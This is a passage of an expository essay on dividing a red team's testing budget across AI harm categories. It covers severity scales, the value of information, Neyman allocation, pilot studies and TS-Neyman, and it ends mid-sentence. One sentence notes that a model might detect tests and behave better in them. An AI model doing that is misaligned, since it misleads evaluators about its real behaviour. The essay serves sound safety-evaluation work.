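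Attempts can only reduce ignorance. For a $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ belief, one more attempt lowers the variance by an expected fraction $1/(a+b+1)$, which is one-eighth in the category with five attempts and about one part in 5,000 in the other. This is an average over the possible results. A failure on the sixth attempt would raise the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.14, because the team could no longer believe that the system almost never fails there.

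The spread of outcomes, by contrast, determines how many attempts a team needs to estimate a rate with a given precision, and Neyman allocation uses it for that purpose. A team that sends attempts wherever outcomes vary most would keep testing the category with 5,000 attempts, even though it has very little left to learn about the rate there.

Testing where uncertainty is greatest is a good way to avoid surprises, but uncertainty depends partly on the prior. The standard deviation of 0.12 comes largely from the flat prior, which treats a failure rate of 90% as being as likely as one of 1%. If results from similar systems justified starting from $\text{Beta}(1, 99)$, with a mean of 0.01, five clean attempts would leave a standard deviation of only 0.009. A team may also have no reason to reduce its uncertainty about a harmless behavior, such as how often its chatbot writes rude limericks.

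### Severity and the choice of scale

The argument for testing the most severe categories is that some failures are too harmful to discover after release. If a system gives someone instructions for a weapon, the developer can patch the system but can't take the instructions back. The usual way to balance severity against frequency is to multiply them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the risk-management standard ISO 31000, which advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood.

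In the worked example, a category's expected harm per conversation is its usage share times its failure rate times its severity. The result depends heavily on the severity numbers. The table compares three sets of them: ranks from 1 to 4, the values from the original example, and those same values with the one for biological weapons help raised to 100,000.

| Category | Ranks 1 to 4 | Original severities | Weapons at 100,000 |
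|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fraud | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Self-harm advice | 0.011 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Biological weapons help | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

All three sets rank the failures in the same order of severity, but each gives a different category the highest expected harm. With the other severities fixed, weapons help has a greater expected harm than fraud once its severity exceeds 15,000. A team that can't tell whether that severity should be 1,000 or 100,000 therefore can't tell which of the two categories has the greater expected harm.

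The ranks in the first column form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), a survey of 24 faults in this kind of risk scoring, explains that multiplying such numbers has no defined meaning. It includes an example from Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would rate the first risk medium and the second high, since both count as frequent and the second spill is bigger. But the first machine spills more fuel overall, at 52.5 pounds a week. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) shows that two scenarios with the same multiplied score can differ in real risk by a factor of almost 1,000.

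Many severity scales for AI have this problem. *MME-Safety* (2026) scores harm from 0 to 10, with irreversible but non-lethal harm at 4 to 6 and lethal or catastrophic harm at 7 to 10. If a team multiplied by these scores, a catastrophe would count for at most two and a half times as much as a permanent injury. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses a scale from 0, for losses of at most a few thousand dollars, to 100, for losses of hundreds of millions of dollars or thousands of deaths. A score of 50 could mean a loss of more than $100 million if the scale is linear, or about $1 million if it is logarithmic.

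Averages of ordinal scores can hide the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a five-level severity scale, where "severe" covers up to a million deaths and "catastrophic" covers more. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied for the highest mean severity, 3.49, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years and competition 16.6%. The definitions of the levels were also partly subjective. The researchers raised the threshold for a financial catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testers said it was too low.

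A success rate also doesn't measure severity. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded an AI agent's actions after an attack, using a scale from no harmful effect to a chain of escalating harmful actions. One defence cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but runs in the two worst grades rose from one to three. Each condition had only 50 runs, so the rise could easily be chance, but a team looking only at success rates would have had no reason to check whether severe outcomes had become more common.

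Some researchers rank harms by severity without estimating how much worse one is than another. *AI Harmonics* (2025) notes that people may readily agree that financial loss is worse than inconvenience and less bad than bodily harm, yet disagree about how much worse. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) rates each reply by its most severe harm and doesn't add harms together. That works for grading a reply, but dividing a budget requires trade-offs between categories. Knowing that help with weapons is worse than help with fraud doesn't tell a team how many fraud attempts to give up for one more weapons attempt.

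A team that multiplies by severity needs a ratio scale, where 20 means 20 times as bad as 1. It can't measure severities, but it can state a range for each and check whether the budget split changes within that range. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical AI, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. It uses those weights because they gave stable rankings of the models, which is useful but doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times the harm of a mild one. A team can also build severity into Neyman weights or the reward of a bandit method, but the same doubts about the numbers apply.

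### What a test is worth

Expected harm still doesn't tell a team where to test. If the developer will block all questions about dangerous pathogens whatever the red team finds, further testing of whether it should is worthless, however severe the category. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends starting from the decision someone has to make and measuring uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available action. On that view, past scores, ignorance and severity matter only as far as they affect decisions.

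Suppose the developer has set a limit on the failure rate in a category and can either release the system as it is or repair it first. Let $q$ be the probability that the rate exceeds the limit, $L$ the loss from releasing a system that exceeds it, and $C$ the cost of the repair, with $C$ smaller than $L$. Without further tests, the better choice has an expected loss of $\min(qL, C)$. If the developer could learn for certain whether the rate exceeds the limit, it would repair only when necessary, at an expected cost of $qC$. The difference is the expected value of perfect information, which *Value of Information* (2017) credits to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work of 1961:

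$$\text{EVPI} = \min(qL,\ C) - qC .$$

Consider two categories, X and Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exceeding the limit | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Loss if released over the limit | 10 | 1,000 |
| Repair cost | 2 | 20 |
| Expected loss from releasing now | 9.5 | 100 |
| Expected loss from repairing now | 2 | 20 |
| Expected loss with perfect information | 1.9 | 2 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.1 | 18 |

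Without more information, the developer should repair both. In X, perfect information would change that decision only one time in 20, saving the repair cost of 2. In Y, it would change the decision nine times in ten, saving 20. Perfect information is therefore worth 180 times as much in Y, although a team that followed past scores would test X.

Greater severity stops raising the value of perfect information here once the developer would repair Y by default. If the loss from releasing Y over the limit were a million instead of 1,000, perfect information would still be worth 18, because the developer would repair Y by default in both cases and could save only the repair cost. But if the loss were 100, the expected loss from releasing without a repair would be 10, so the developer would release by default. Perfect information would then be valuable because it prevented failures, and would be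 worth $10 - 2 = 8$.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test detects a rate over the limit 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. In Y, a clean result lowers the probability of exceeding the limit from 0.10 to 0.012. The expected loss from release falls to about 12, so the developer can skip the repair, and the test is worth 6.4 on average. In X, a clean result still leaves a probability of 0.68. The developer would repair anyway, so the same test is worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing in Y if the loss were 10,000, because the developer would then repair even after a clean result. More severe categories can therefore need stronger tests before testing can help with this decision.

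Conservation planners use the same reasoning. *Beyond expected values* (2023) estimates the value of a one-year trial in which planners release five-year-old turtles and count the survivors. If six or fewer survive, they should switch from releasing four-year-olds to three-year-olds. If exactly seven survive, they should keep their original plan, so the result has no value to them.

### When the calculation misleads

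The example treats a test as a single purchase, but a red team can buy attempts a few at a time. Suppose that Y has a failure rate of 5% if it exceeds the limit and never fails otherwise. One clean attempt barely changes the probability that Y exceeds the limit, so the developer still repairs. It would release only after 34 clean attempts in a row. The early attempts look worthless when judged one at a time, yet a batch of 34 is worth about 0.9 and a batch of 100 about 17. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) notes that many systems value only the next test because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. A red team can avoid the worst of this problem by valuing batches of several sizes.

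The choice of prior can largely determine the probability $q$. For a category with five clean attempts and a limit of 5%, the probability that the rate exceeds the limit is $0.95^6$, about 0.74, with the flat prior, but $0.95^{104}$, about 0.005, with the $\text{Beta}(1, 99)$ prior. The severity problem also returns, because $L$ and $C$ must be on the same scale, so a developer has to say how many dollars or weeks of work it would spend to avoid a given harm.

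The calculation also assumes that each category involves a separate decision. If one round of retraining costing 20 would repair both X and Y, perfect information about Y would be worth about 9.5 instead of 18, because skipping the retraining after a good result for Y would leave the likely problem in X unrepaired. The calculation also assumes that the developer will act on the result. If the launch date is fixed and no finding could change it or lead to a repair, the test has no value for the release decision.

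Test results must also reflect how the system behaves in use. If a model detects tests and behaves better in them, more attempts will make the team more confident in a wrong conclusion. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) proposes using game theory to examine when test results can support a safety claim.

Even when the assumptions hold, aiming tests at a decision may not help a team with a small budget. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compares two ways of planning tests of teams of people and AI agents, one aimed at a particular deployment decision and the other at reducing uncertainty in general. The plan aimed at the decision did not catch up until 8,000 measurements, when it scored 32.9% against 31.3%. At 20,000, it scored 76.6% against 58.8%. A red team with 1,000 attempts may not be able to tell the two approaches apart.

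The example covers only one use of a test, deciding whether to repair. Developers also need examples of failures to know what to repair. In X the decision to repair is nearly certain, but if the repair would fail without 200 new examples, the attempts that produce them could be worth far more than 0.1. Low past scores are then a good reason to test until the developer has enough examples to make and check the repair.

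## Neyman allocation

To best measure how often a system fails overall, a team should give each category attempts in proportion to its weight in the overall rate times the standard deviation of its outcomes. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who derived it in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) for surveys of people. One such survey described the Polish working class by sampling small census districts. Workers were numerous in some parts of the country and nearly absent in others, so it made little sense to sample the same percentage of districts everywhere.

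The Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff had published the idea in 1923, but Neyman did not cite him. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, say the charitable interpretation is that the omission was an oversight. They think Neyman's paper had more influence because it gave practitioners a recipe, while Tchouproff's papers were abstract and far from any application.

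### The stratified estimate

A stratum is a group that statisticians sample separately, which here means a harm category. Let $W_h$ be the weight of category $h$ in the overall rate. The weights add up to 1, and in the worked example they are the usage shares. The team makes $n_h$ attempts in category $h$, drawn at random from that category's stated distribution, and observes a share $\hat p_h$ of failures. The stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is

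$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h \hat p_h .$$

Because the weights account for usage, the team doesn't have to divide its attempts in proportion to usage. Suppose it makes 250 attempts in each category and sees 50 harassment failures, 25 fraud failures, 5 self-harm failures and no weapons failures. The raw attack success rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. The stratified estimate is $0.50 \times 0.20 + 0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.19 \times 0.02 + 0 = 0.134$, or 13.4%, which is close to the true overall rate.

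Each $\hat p_h$ has variance $S_h^2/n_h$, where $S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ is the standard deviation of a single outcome. Multiplying an estimate by $W_h$ multiplies its variance by $W_h^2$, and the variances of independent estimates add up, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h} .$$

This treats the weights as known. If the usage shares are wrong, the estimate is biased.

### Deriving the rule

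The problem is to make this variance as small as possible when the $n_h$ must add up to $n$. Write $a_h = W_h S_h$ and let $A$ be the sum of the $a_h$. Then

$$\sum_h \frac{a_h^2}{n_h} = \frac{A^2}{n} + \sum_h n_h\left(\frac{a_h}{n_h} - \frac{A}{n}\right)^2 ,$$

as multiplying out the square confirms. The first term on the right is the same for every split. The second is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when $a_h/n_h$ is the same in every category. The best split is therefore

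$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_g W_g S_g}, \qquad \text{with variance} \qquad \frac{\left(\sum_g W_g S_g\right)^2}{n} .$$

Neyman's own argument has the same form. He rewrote the variance so that only one term depended on the split, then chose the split that made that term zero.

The formula rarely gives whole numbers. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, who apply the rule to the evaluation of AI models, describe an exact method. One more attempt in a category that already has $n_h$ lowers the variance by

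$$\frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)} .$$

If the team gives every category one attempt and then adds each further attempt where this reduction is largest, the result after each addition is the best whole-number split of that many attempts.

### The split for the overall rate

The table applies the rule to the worked example.

| Category | $W_h$ | $S_h$ | $W_h S_h$ | Attempts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
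| Harassment | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.2000 | 631 |
| Fraud | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.0900 | 284 |
| Self-harm advice | 0.19 | 0.140 | 0.0266 | 84 |
| Biological weapons help | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.0003 | 1 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.3169 | 1,000 |

For harassment, the calculation is $1000 \times 0.2000/0.3169 = 631$. The three obvious splits have these variances:

- Neyman allocation: $0.3169^2/1000 = 0.000100$
- Usage shares (500, 300, 190 and 10 attempts): $0.000111$
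- Equal split (250 each): $(0.2000^2 + 0.0900^2 + 0.0266^2 + 0.0003^2)/250 = 0.000195$

Neyman allocation gives a variance about 49% lower than an equal split does, but only 9% lower than a split by usage. To match its precision, an equal split would need about 1,940 attempts and a split by usage would need about 1,100.

Survey statisticians know this pattern well. According to *Stratification*, a chapter of a survey-sampling textbook, the gain over a proportional split is usually small, and practitioners often prefer the proportional split for that reason. The difference between the two variances is

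$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h (S_h - \bar S)^2, \qquad \bar S = \sum_h W_h S_h ,$$

so it is small when most of the weight lies in categories with similar standard deviations. In the example, 80% of the weight is in categories with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3.

The gain can be much larger if the team measures failures across all of a chatbot's traffic. Suppose 1% of conversations touch on dangerous subjects, and the chatbot fails on 30% of those but only 0.01% of the rest. A split by usage gives the dangerous subjects 10 attempts out of 1,000, while Neyman allocation gives them 316. The variance of the estimated failure rate is more than ten times as large with the usage split.

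Small departures from the best split raise the variance only slightly, because the increase depends on the square of the departure. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* (2018) studies compromises between proportional and Neyman splits and proves that the variance changes little near the best one. In the worked example, a split halfway between the usage shares and Neyman allocation has a variance only about 3% above the minimum. A team can therefore use the rule with approximate failure rates, though having to estimate them during testing creates other problems.

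The weights can matter more than the failure rates. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is never above 0.5, so help with biological weapons, which makes up 1% of the usage, would get at most about 16 of the 1,000 attempts even if the system failed there half the time.

### Adding severity and cost

The overall failure rate counts an insult and a weapons recipe as one failure each. A team may instead want to measure expected harm per conversation, $\sum_h W_h v_h p_h$, where $v_h$ is the severity of a failure in category $h$. Severity then multiplies the weight, and the best split becomes

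$$n_h \propto W_h v_h S_h .$$

| Category | $W_h S_h$ | Severity | $W_h v_h S_h$ | Attempts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.2000 | 1 | 0.200 | 134 |
| Fraud | 0.0900 | 5 | 0.450 | 300 |
| Self-harm advice | 0.0266 | 20 | 0.532 | 355 |
| Biological weapons help | 0.0003 | 1,000 | 0.316 | 211 |
| Total | | | 1.498 | 1,000 |

The true expected harm is 0.336. Its estimate has a standard error (the square root of its variance) of $1.498/\sqrt{1000} = 0.047$ with this split and 0.050 with an equal split, about 6% larger. The equal split does nearly as well because severity happens to rise about as fast as usage and standard deviation fall. If the severity of a weapons failure were 100,000 instead of 1,000, weapons help would get 964 attempts.

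The formula also assumes that all failures in a category are equally severe. If they are not, $v_h S_h$ should be replaced by the standard deviation of the harm per attempt, which can be much larger. For example, the merged "danger to life" category combines self-harm advice and weapons help. It would get 487 of the 1,000 attempts using its average severity of about 23, but 700 using the correct standard deviation. The rare weapons failures make the harm per attempt far more variable than it would be if every failure had the average severity.

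Unequal costs need only a small change to the derivation. If an attempt in category $h$ costs $c_h$, let $b_h = c_h n_h$ be the money spent there. The variance becomes $\sum_h (W_h S_h \sqrt{c_h})^2 / b_h$, which is the earlier problem with money in place of attempts. The team should therefore spend in proportion to $W_h S_h\sqrt{c_h}$, and dividing by the cost per attempt gives

$$n_h = B\,\frac{W_h S_h/\sqrt{c_h}}{\sum_g W_g S_g\sqrt{c_g}}$$

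for a total budget of $B$. The manual for SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a tool for drawing survey samples, gives the same rule and notes that it also minimises the cost of reaching a chosen variance.

Because of the square root, a category that becomes more expensive gets fewer attempts but a larger share of the money. Suppose the team is measuring expected harm with 1,000 units of money, and expert grading raises the cost of a weapons attempt to 16 units while other attempts cost one. The best split is about 82, 184 and 218 attempts for the other three categories and 32 for weapons help. Weapons help falls from 211 attempts to 32, but its share of the spending rises from 21% to just over half.

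### Equal relative precision

A standard error of 0.01 is small for harassment, which has a failure rate of 0.20. It is useless for weapons help, where it is ten times the rate. A team that publishes a separate rate for each category may therefore want every standard error to be the same fraction of its rate. That fraction is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)/n_h}}{p_h} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p_h}{p_h n_h}} ,$$

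so it is equal across categories when $n_h$ is proportional to $(1-p_h)/p_h$. Usage and severity have no effect on this split.

| Category | $(1-p_h)/p_h$ | Attempts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 | 4 |
| Fraud | 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 | 8 |
| Self-harm advice | 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 | 46 |
| Biological weapons help | 0.999 / 0.001 = 999 | 942 |
| Total | 1,061 | 1,000 |

The precision is equal but very poor. Before rounding, every category has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{1061/1000}$, or 103%, and the team can expect just under one failure in each. Reducing the relative standard error to 20% would take $1061/0.2^2$, or about 26,500 attempts, nearly 25,000 of them on weapons. A team with 1,000 attempts should probably give up on equal relative precision for categories this different, or find a more efficient way to sample the rare failures.

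### Different goals behind "measure the rate"

A manager who asks a red team to "measure the failure rate" could mean any of these goals. The next table shows the standard error of three estimates under each split. The true values are 0.134 for the overall rate, 0.336 for expected harm and 0.001 for the weapons rate.

| Split | Attempts | Overall rate | Expected harm | Weapons rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
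| Neyman, overall rate | 631 / 284 / 84 / 1 | 0.010 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Neyman, expected harm | 134 / 300 / 355 / 211 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.0022 |
| Equal relative precision | 4 / 8 / 46 / 942 | 0.105 | 0.20 | 0.0010 |
| Usage shares | 500 / 300 / 190 / 10 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| Equal | 250 / 250 / 250 / 250 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.0020 |

The best split for one goal can be very bad for another. With only one weapons attempt, a failure would add $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$ to the estimate of expected harm, about 30 times the true total. If the attempt found no failure, as would nearly always happen, the estimate would leave out weapons harm.

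Neyman warned that if surveyors don't know in advance which characteristic they will study, a wrong adjustment can give a larger variance than a proportional split, so the proportional split is the best general advice. In the example, using the expected-harm split to estimate the overall rate gives nearly three times the variance of a split by usage shares.

For a red team, the equal split may be a better compromise than the proportional split based on usage shares. The equal split is never the best in the table, but its standard error is at most about twice the smallest in any column. The proportional split's standard error for weapons is about ten times the smallest. This may not hold for another list of categories.

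When the goal is a decision, minimizing the variance of an estimate is not quite the right target. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) considers a developer who must decide whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, within some tolerance. An AI judge predicts the result for every prompt. People then label prompts one at a time and stop when the evidence is conclusive.

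Neyman allocation sends few labels to prompts on which the judge is confident. If the judge is wrong on one of these prompts and it is sampled, the error would move the estimate a long way, because the calculation divides each error by the prompt's chance of selection. A test that limits the risk of a wrong decision must allow for such errors, so evidence builds up slowly even if none occur. Zhou and colleagues found that improving the judge from 93.3% to 99.9% accuracy actually increased the number of labels people had to make under Neyman allocation. Their own method samples each prompt at least in proportion to how far its result could fall below the prediction. These findings concern tests that can stop at any time, so they don't count against using Neyman allocation for a single estimate from a fixed budget.

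### Minimum numbers and the worst-measured category

Few teams would be happy to make only one attempt on biological weapons. One attempt is also too few to calculate a standard error, a problem that *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* (2017) describes for surveys of small regions. Neyman doubted that it was always wise to leave out a stratum where only 5% of people were workers. Such a stratum might contain as many workers in total as one where they made up 60%, and the two groups' family conditions might be very different.

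One remedy is to divide part of the budget equally and the rest by Neyman allocation, an approach that *Stratification* calls balanced allocation. If the team first gives each category 50 attempts and divides the other 800 by Neyman allocation, the split is 555, 277, 117 and 51, and the standard error of the overall rate rises by about 3%. If the team instead raises only the categories that would otherwise get fewer than 50 attempts, the split is 600, 270, 80 and 50, and the standard error rises by about 2.5%.

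This is a small sacrifice for a check on the assumed rates. If an update had raised the weapons failure rate to 10%, 50 attempts would produce at least one failure with probability 0.995. At the assumed rate of 0.001, that probability is only about 0.05, so the minimum mainly protects against large mistakes.

Another option is to protect whichever category has the least precise estimate. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, give one formula that covers this goal and Neyman's. They combine the variances of the category estimates into a single number, with a parameter $r$ that sets how much the largest variances count. The best split is

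$$n_h \propto S_h^{2r/(r+1)} .$$

With $r = 1$, the number is the sum of the variances and the split is proportional to $S_h$. This is Neyman allocation with equal weights, and in the example it gives 459, 344, 161 and 36 attempts. As $r$ grows without limit, only the largest variance counts, and the split becomes proportional to $S_h^2$, which gives 591, 333, 72 and 4 attempts.

The second of these splits is a minimax rule because it minimises the width of the widest confidence interval, as Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2026) point out in *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation*. In the example, it gives every category a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, whereas an equal split gives harassment a standard error of 2.5.

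The minimax rule, which protects the worst-measured category, cuts weapons help from 36 attempts to 4 when the team measures error in percentage points, because harassment outcomes vary most and its rate is therefore the hardest to measure. If the team measures error relative to each rate instead, weapons help is the hardest, and the minimax split is 4, 8, 46 and 942, the same as for equal relative precision. A team therefore has to choose between absolute and relative error before adopting a minimax rule.

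### Why the rule does not help find new failures

The standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the same for a failure rate of 1% as for one of 99%. With equal weights, Neyman allocation therefore gives both categories the same number of attempts, although 100 attempts would produce about one failure in the first and 99 in the second. Aznag and colleagues point out more generally that their objective depends only on a group's variance, not its mean. In the usual bandit problem, by contrast, a program looks for the option with the best average result.

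The rule also doesn't account for whether a failure is new. The failure rate and standard deviation for fraud are the same whether every failure comes from one role-play prompt or each comes from a different weakness. In the worked example, the split for the overall rate would produce about 156 failures, 126 of them in harassment, where the team already knows the system fails often. The probability of finding a weapons failure would be 0.001.

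Another limitation is that Neyman allocation assumes each category's attempts are sampled at random from a fixed distribution. A tester who finds a promising attack and spends the next hour on variants of it breaks this assumption. The usage weights do not correct the resulting bias, because they adjust only for how many attempts each category got.

A split chosen for measurement can also be good for finding failures. The split for equal relative precision puts 942 of the 1,000 attempts into weapons help, which gives a 0.61 probability of finding at least one failure there, compared with 0.63 if all 1,000 went there. But weapons help gets that many attempts only because failures there are rare. If the rarest failures were harmless, the same formula would spend most of the budget on them.

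## Dividing effort when the variances are unknown

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation of each category's outcomes, but that depends on the failure rate the team is trying to measure. Teams usually estimate it with a pilot, a small first round of attempts in every category, and use the results to divide the rest of the budget. This works well when failures are common, but when they are rare the pilot usually finds none, and a team that uses the pilot's estimates without adjustment can do worse than if it had split the budget equally.

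### The two-stage design

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use a two-stage design to estimate how often a language model answers correctly. They check 10 answers from each group, estimate the groups' standard deviations, and divide the remaining checks accordingly. A red team with $n$ attempts and $H$ categories could do the same:

1. Make $m$ attempts in each category and count the failures, $x_h$.
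2. Estimate each failure rate as $x_h/m$, and from it the standard deviation $\hat S_h$.
3. Divide the remaining $n - Hm$ attempts in proportion to $W_h \hat S_h$.

This is the plug-in rule, because it plugs the estimates into Neyman's formula as if they were the true values.

In the worked example, 10 attempts in each category might produce two harassment failures, one fraud failure and none in the other two categories. The estimated standard deviations would then be 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0. Harassment would get 662 of the remaining 960 attempts and fraud would get 298. Self-harm advice and biological weapons help would get none, so the team would report a failure rate of zero for both.

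Such a result is quite likely, because a pilot of 10 finds no failures with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, which is 0.82 for self-harm advice and 0.99 for weapons help. Missing the failures in both categories would hardly affect the estimate of the overall failure rate, since they contribute only about 0.004 of the total of 0.134. But the estimate of expected harm would miss about a quarter of the total (0.086 of 0.336). A pilot for fraud also finds no failures about 35% of the time, and the estimate of the overall rate would then miss 22% of the failures.

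A somewhat longer pilot does not solve the problem. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) recommends a pilot of roughly $n^{2/3}$ observations in total for experiments that compare a treated group with a control group. That would be 100 attempts out of 1,000, or 25 in each of our four categories, and the weapons pilot would still have a 0.975 probability of finding no failures. The team would need 693 attempts in the weapons category alone to have an even chance of seeing at least one failure.

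### Pseudo-counts

Choi and colleagues avoid estimates of zero by adding half a success and half a failure to each pilot. The estimated failure rate becomes

$$\tilde p_h = \frac{x_h + 1/2}{m + 1} .$$

With no failures in 10 attempts, the smoothed failure rate is $0.5/11 = 0.045$ instead of zero, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.045 \times 0.955} = 0.21$. The table shows how this changes the split of the whole budget, including the pilot attempts.

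| Category | Pilot failures | True $S_h$ | $\hat S_h$ with pseudo-counts | Attempts, plug-in | Attempts, pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 672 | 578 |
| Fraud | 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 308 | 289 |
| Self-harm advice | 0 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 10 | 117 |
| Biological weapons help | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 10 | 16 |

The last column is close to the ideal split of 631, 284, 84 and 1. If the team had fixed the column's numbers in advance, the variance of the overall rate would be about 3% above the minimum.

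Pseudo-counts work less well when the team weights categories by severity. Self-harm advice and weapons help have the same pilot result, so they get the same estimated standard deviation, although the true one for weapons help is less than a quarter as large. Because weapons help has a severity weight of 1,000, that overestimate raises its share from the ideal 211 attempts to 566. The variance of the expected-harm estimate is then about 38% higher than with an equal split. If results from similar systems justified a $\text{Beta}(1, 99)$ prior for weapons help, that category would get about 379 attempts, but the estimate would still be only about as precise as with an equal split.

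Yamin's own solution uses a confidence interval for each standard deviation. With two groups, it puts the midpoint of each interval into Neyman's formula. After 10 attempts with no failures, a 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to about 0.31, so the interval for the standard deviation runs from 0 to 0.46, with a midpoint of 0.23. When the pilot provides little information about either group, the two midpoints are similar and the split stays near equal. It moves towards Neyman allocation only as the intervals narrow. A fixed minimum for each category also ensures that no category gets too few attempts, but Yamin objects that the team has to choose it before seeing any data. The team could set it too high to allow justified changes to the split, or too low to give much protection.

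### Using the pilot in the final estimate

Pooling all the attempts in a category and reporting the share that failed gives a biased estimate, because the pilot's result influenced how many attempts followed. Suppose a category has a failure rate of 10%. The team makes 10 attempts, stops if none fail, and otherwise makes 90 more. The pooled failure rate would average 6.9%, because the estimate stays at zero after a pilot with no failures, while later attempts dilute the results of pilots that happened to find many.

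*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by averaging the pilot and second-stage rates with weights fixed before testing begins. The result is unbiased as long as every category gets at least one new attempt in the second stage. For a fixed pool of answers, Choi and colleagues have another unbiased method, in which each pilot answer represents only itself and the second sample represents the rest of the pool. In a large pool, the pilot then contributes almost nothing to the estimate, so a team that wants its pilot attempts to inform the estimate should prefer fixed weights.

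### When a small pilot does worse than an equal split

Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, worked out when the plug-in rule does worse than an equal split between two groups. They kept the pilot small while letting the main experiment grow without limit, so the errors in the pilot's estimates never became negligible. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the plug-in rule did worse whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range narrowed to between 0.81 and 1.23. In ten completed experiments from an economics registry, they found that the groups' standard deviations were often similar enough for the rule to do worse than an equal split.

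Using a pilot to set the split can also do more harm than good. In a two-group experiment, knowing the standard deviations exactly can at most halve the variance of the estimate compared with an equal split, but a misleading pilot can increase it without limit.

The range in which the plug-in rule loses is wider when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that much of their variation comes from rare extreme values. Cai and Rafi show that, for large enough pilots, the range extends about $\sqrt{V/m}$ on either side of 1, where $m$ is here the size of the whole pilot and

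$$V = \frac{\kappa_1 + \kappa_0 - 2}{4}$$

depends on the kurtosis $\kappa$ of each group. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which gives $V = 1$. A yes-or-no outcome has a kurtosis of $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$, which is about 3 for harassment, 48 for self-harm advice and 998 for weapons help. By this formula, two categories that each fail 2% of the time need a pilot more than 20 times as large as normal outcomes would, and two that fail 0.1% of the time need one about 500 times as large.

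Yamin simulated the rules on data modelled on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30, the plug-in rule's average loss was infinite in six of nine settings because it sometimes left a group with no observations. The equal split never lost more than 5.6% compared with the ideal. Yamin's interval rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than the equal split. With a pilot of 500, it achieved 47% of the possible gain in a stratified design, compared with 31% for the plug-in rule.

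These results may understate the value of pilots for red teams. Knowing the true variances can cut the variance of the estimate by up to three-quarters with four categories, a larger gain than is possible with two groups. An equal split is also a poor fallback when the groups have very different weights. Choi and colleagues measured the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of academic questions, grouping its answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points with an equal split and 2.46 with a split proportional to group size, which needs no pilot. Neyman allocation based on the true variances reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.41.

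### TS-Neyman

A team can update its estimates after every attempt instead of committing to an allocation after one pilot. The plug-in rule is still dangerous if the team always tests wherever the estimated gain is largest, because a category whose variance is wrongly estimated as zero will never get another attempt to correct the estimate.

TS-Neyman, the method of Morikawa and colleagues, adds deliberate randomness to prevent this. It borrows the idea from Thompson sampling, which red teams can also use to find failures, but here the aim is a precise estimate. The method has four steps:

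1. Make at least two attempts in each category.
2. For each category, draw a plausible variance $\tilde S_h^2$ from the current belief about it.
3. Put the draw into the earlier formula for the reduction in variance from one more attempt:

$$\frac{N_h^2 \tilde S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)} .$$

4. Make the next attempt in the category with the largest result, update the belief about that category, and return to step 2.

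Here $N_h$ is the number of items in the category, which plays the same role as the usage share $W_h$. The belief about each variance is an inverse chi-squared distribution. To draw from it, the program calculates

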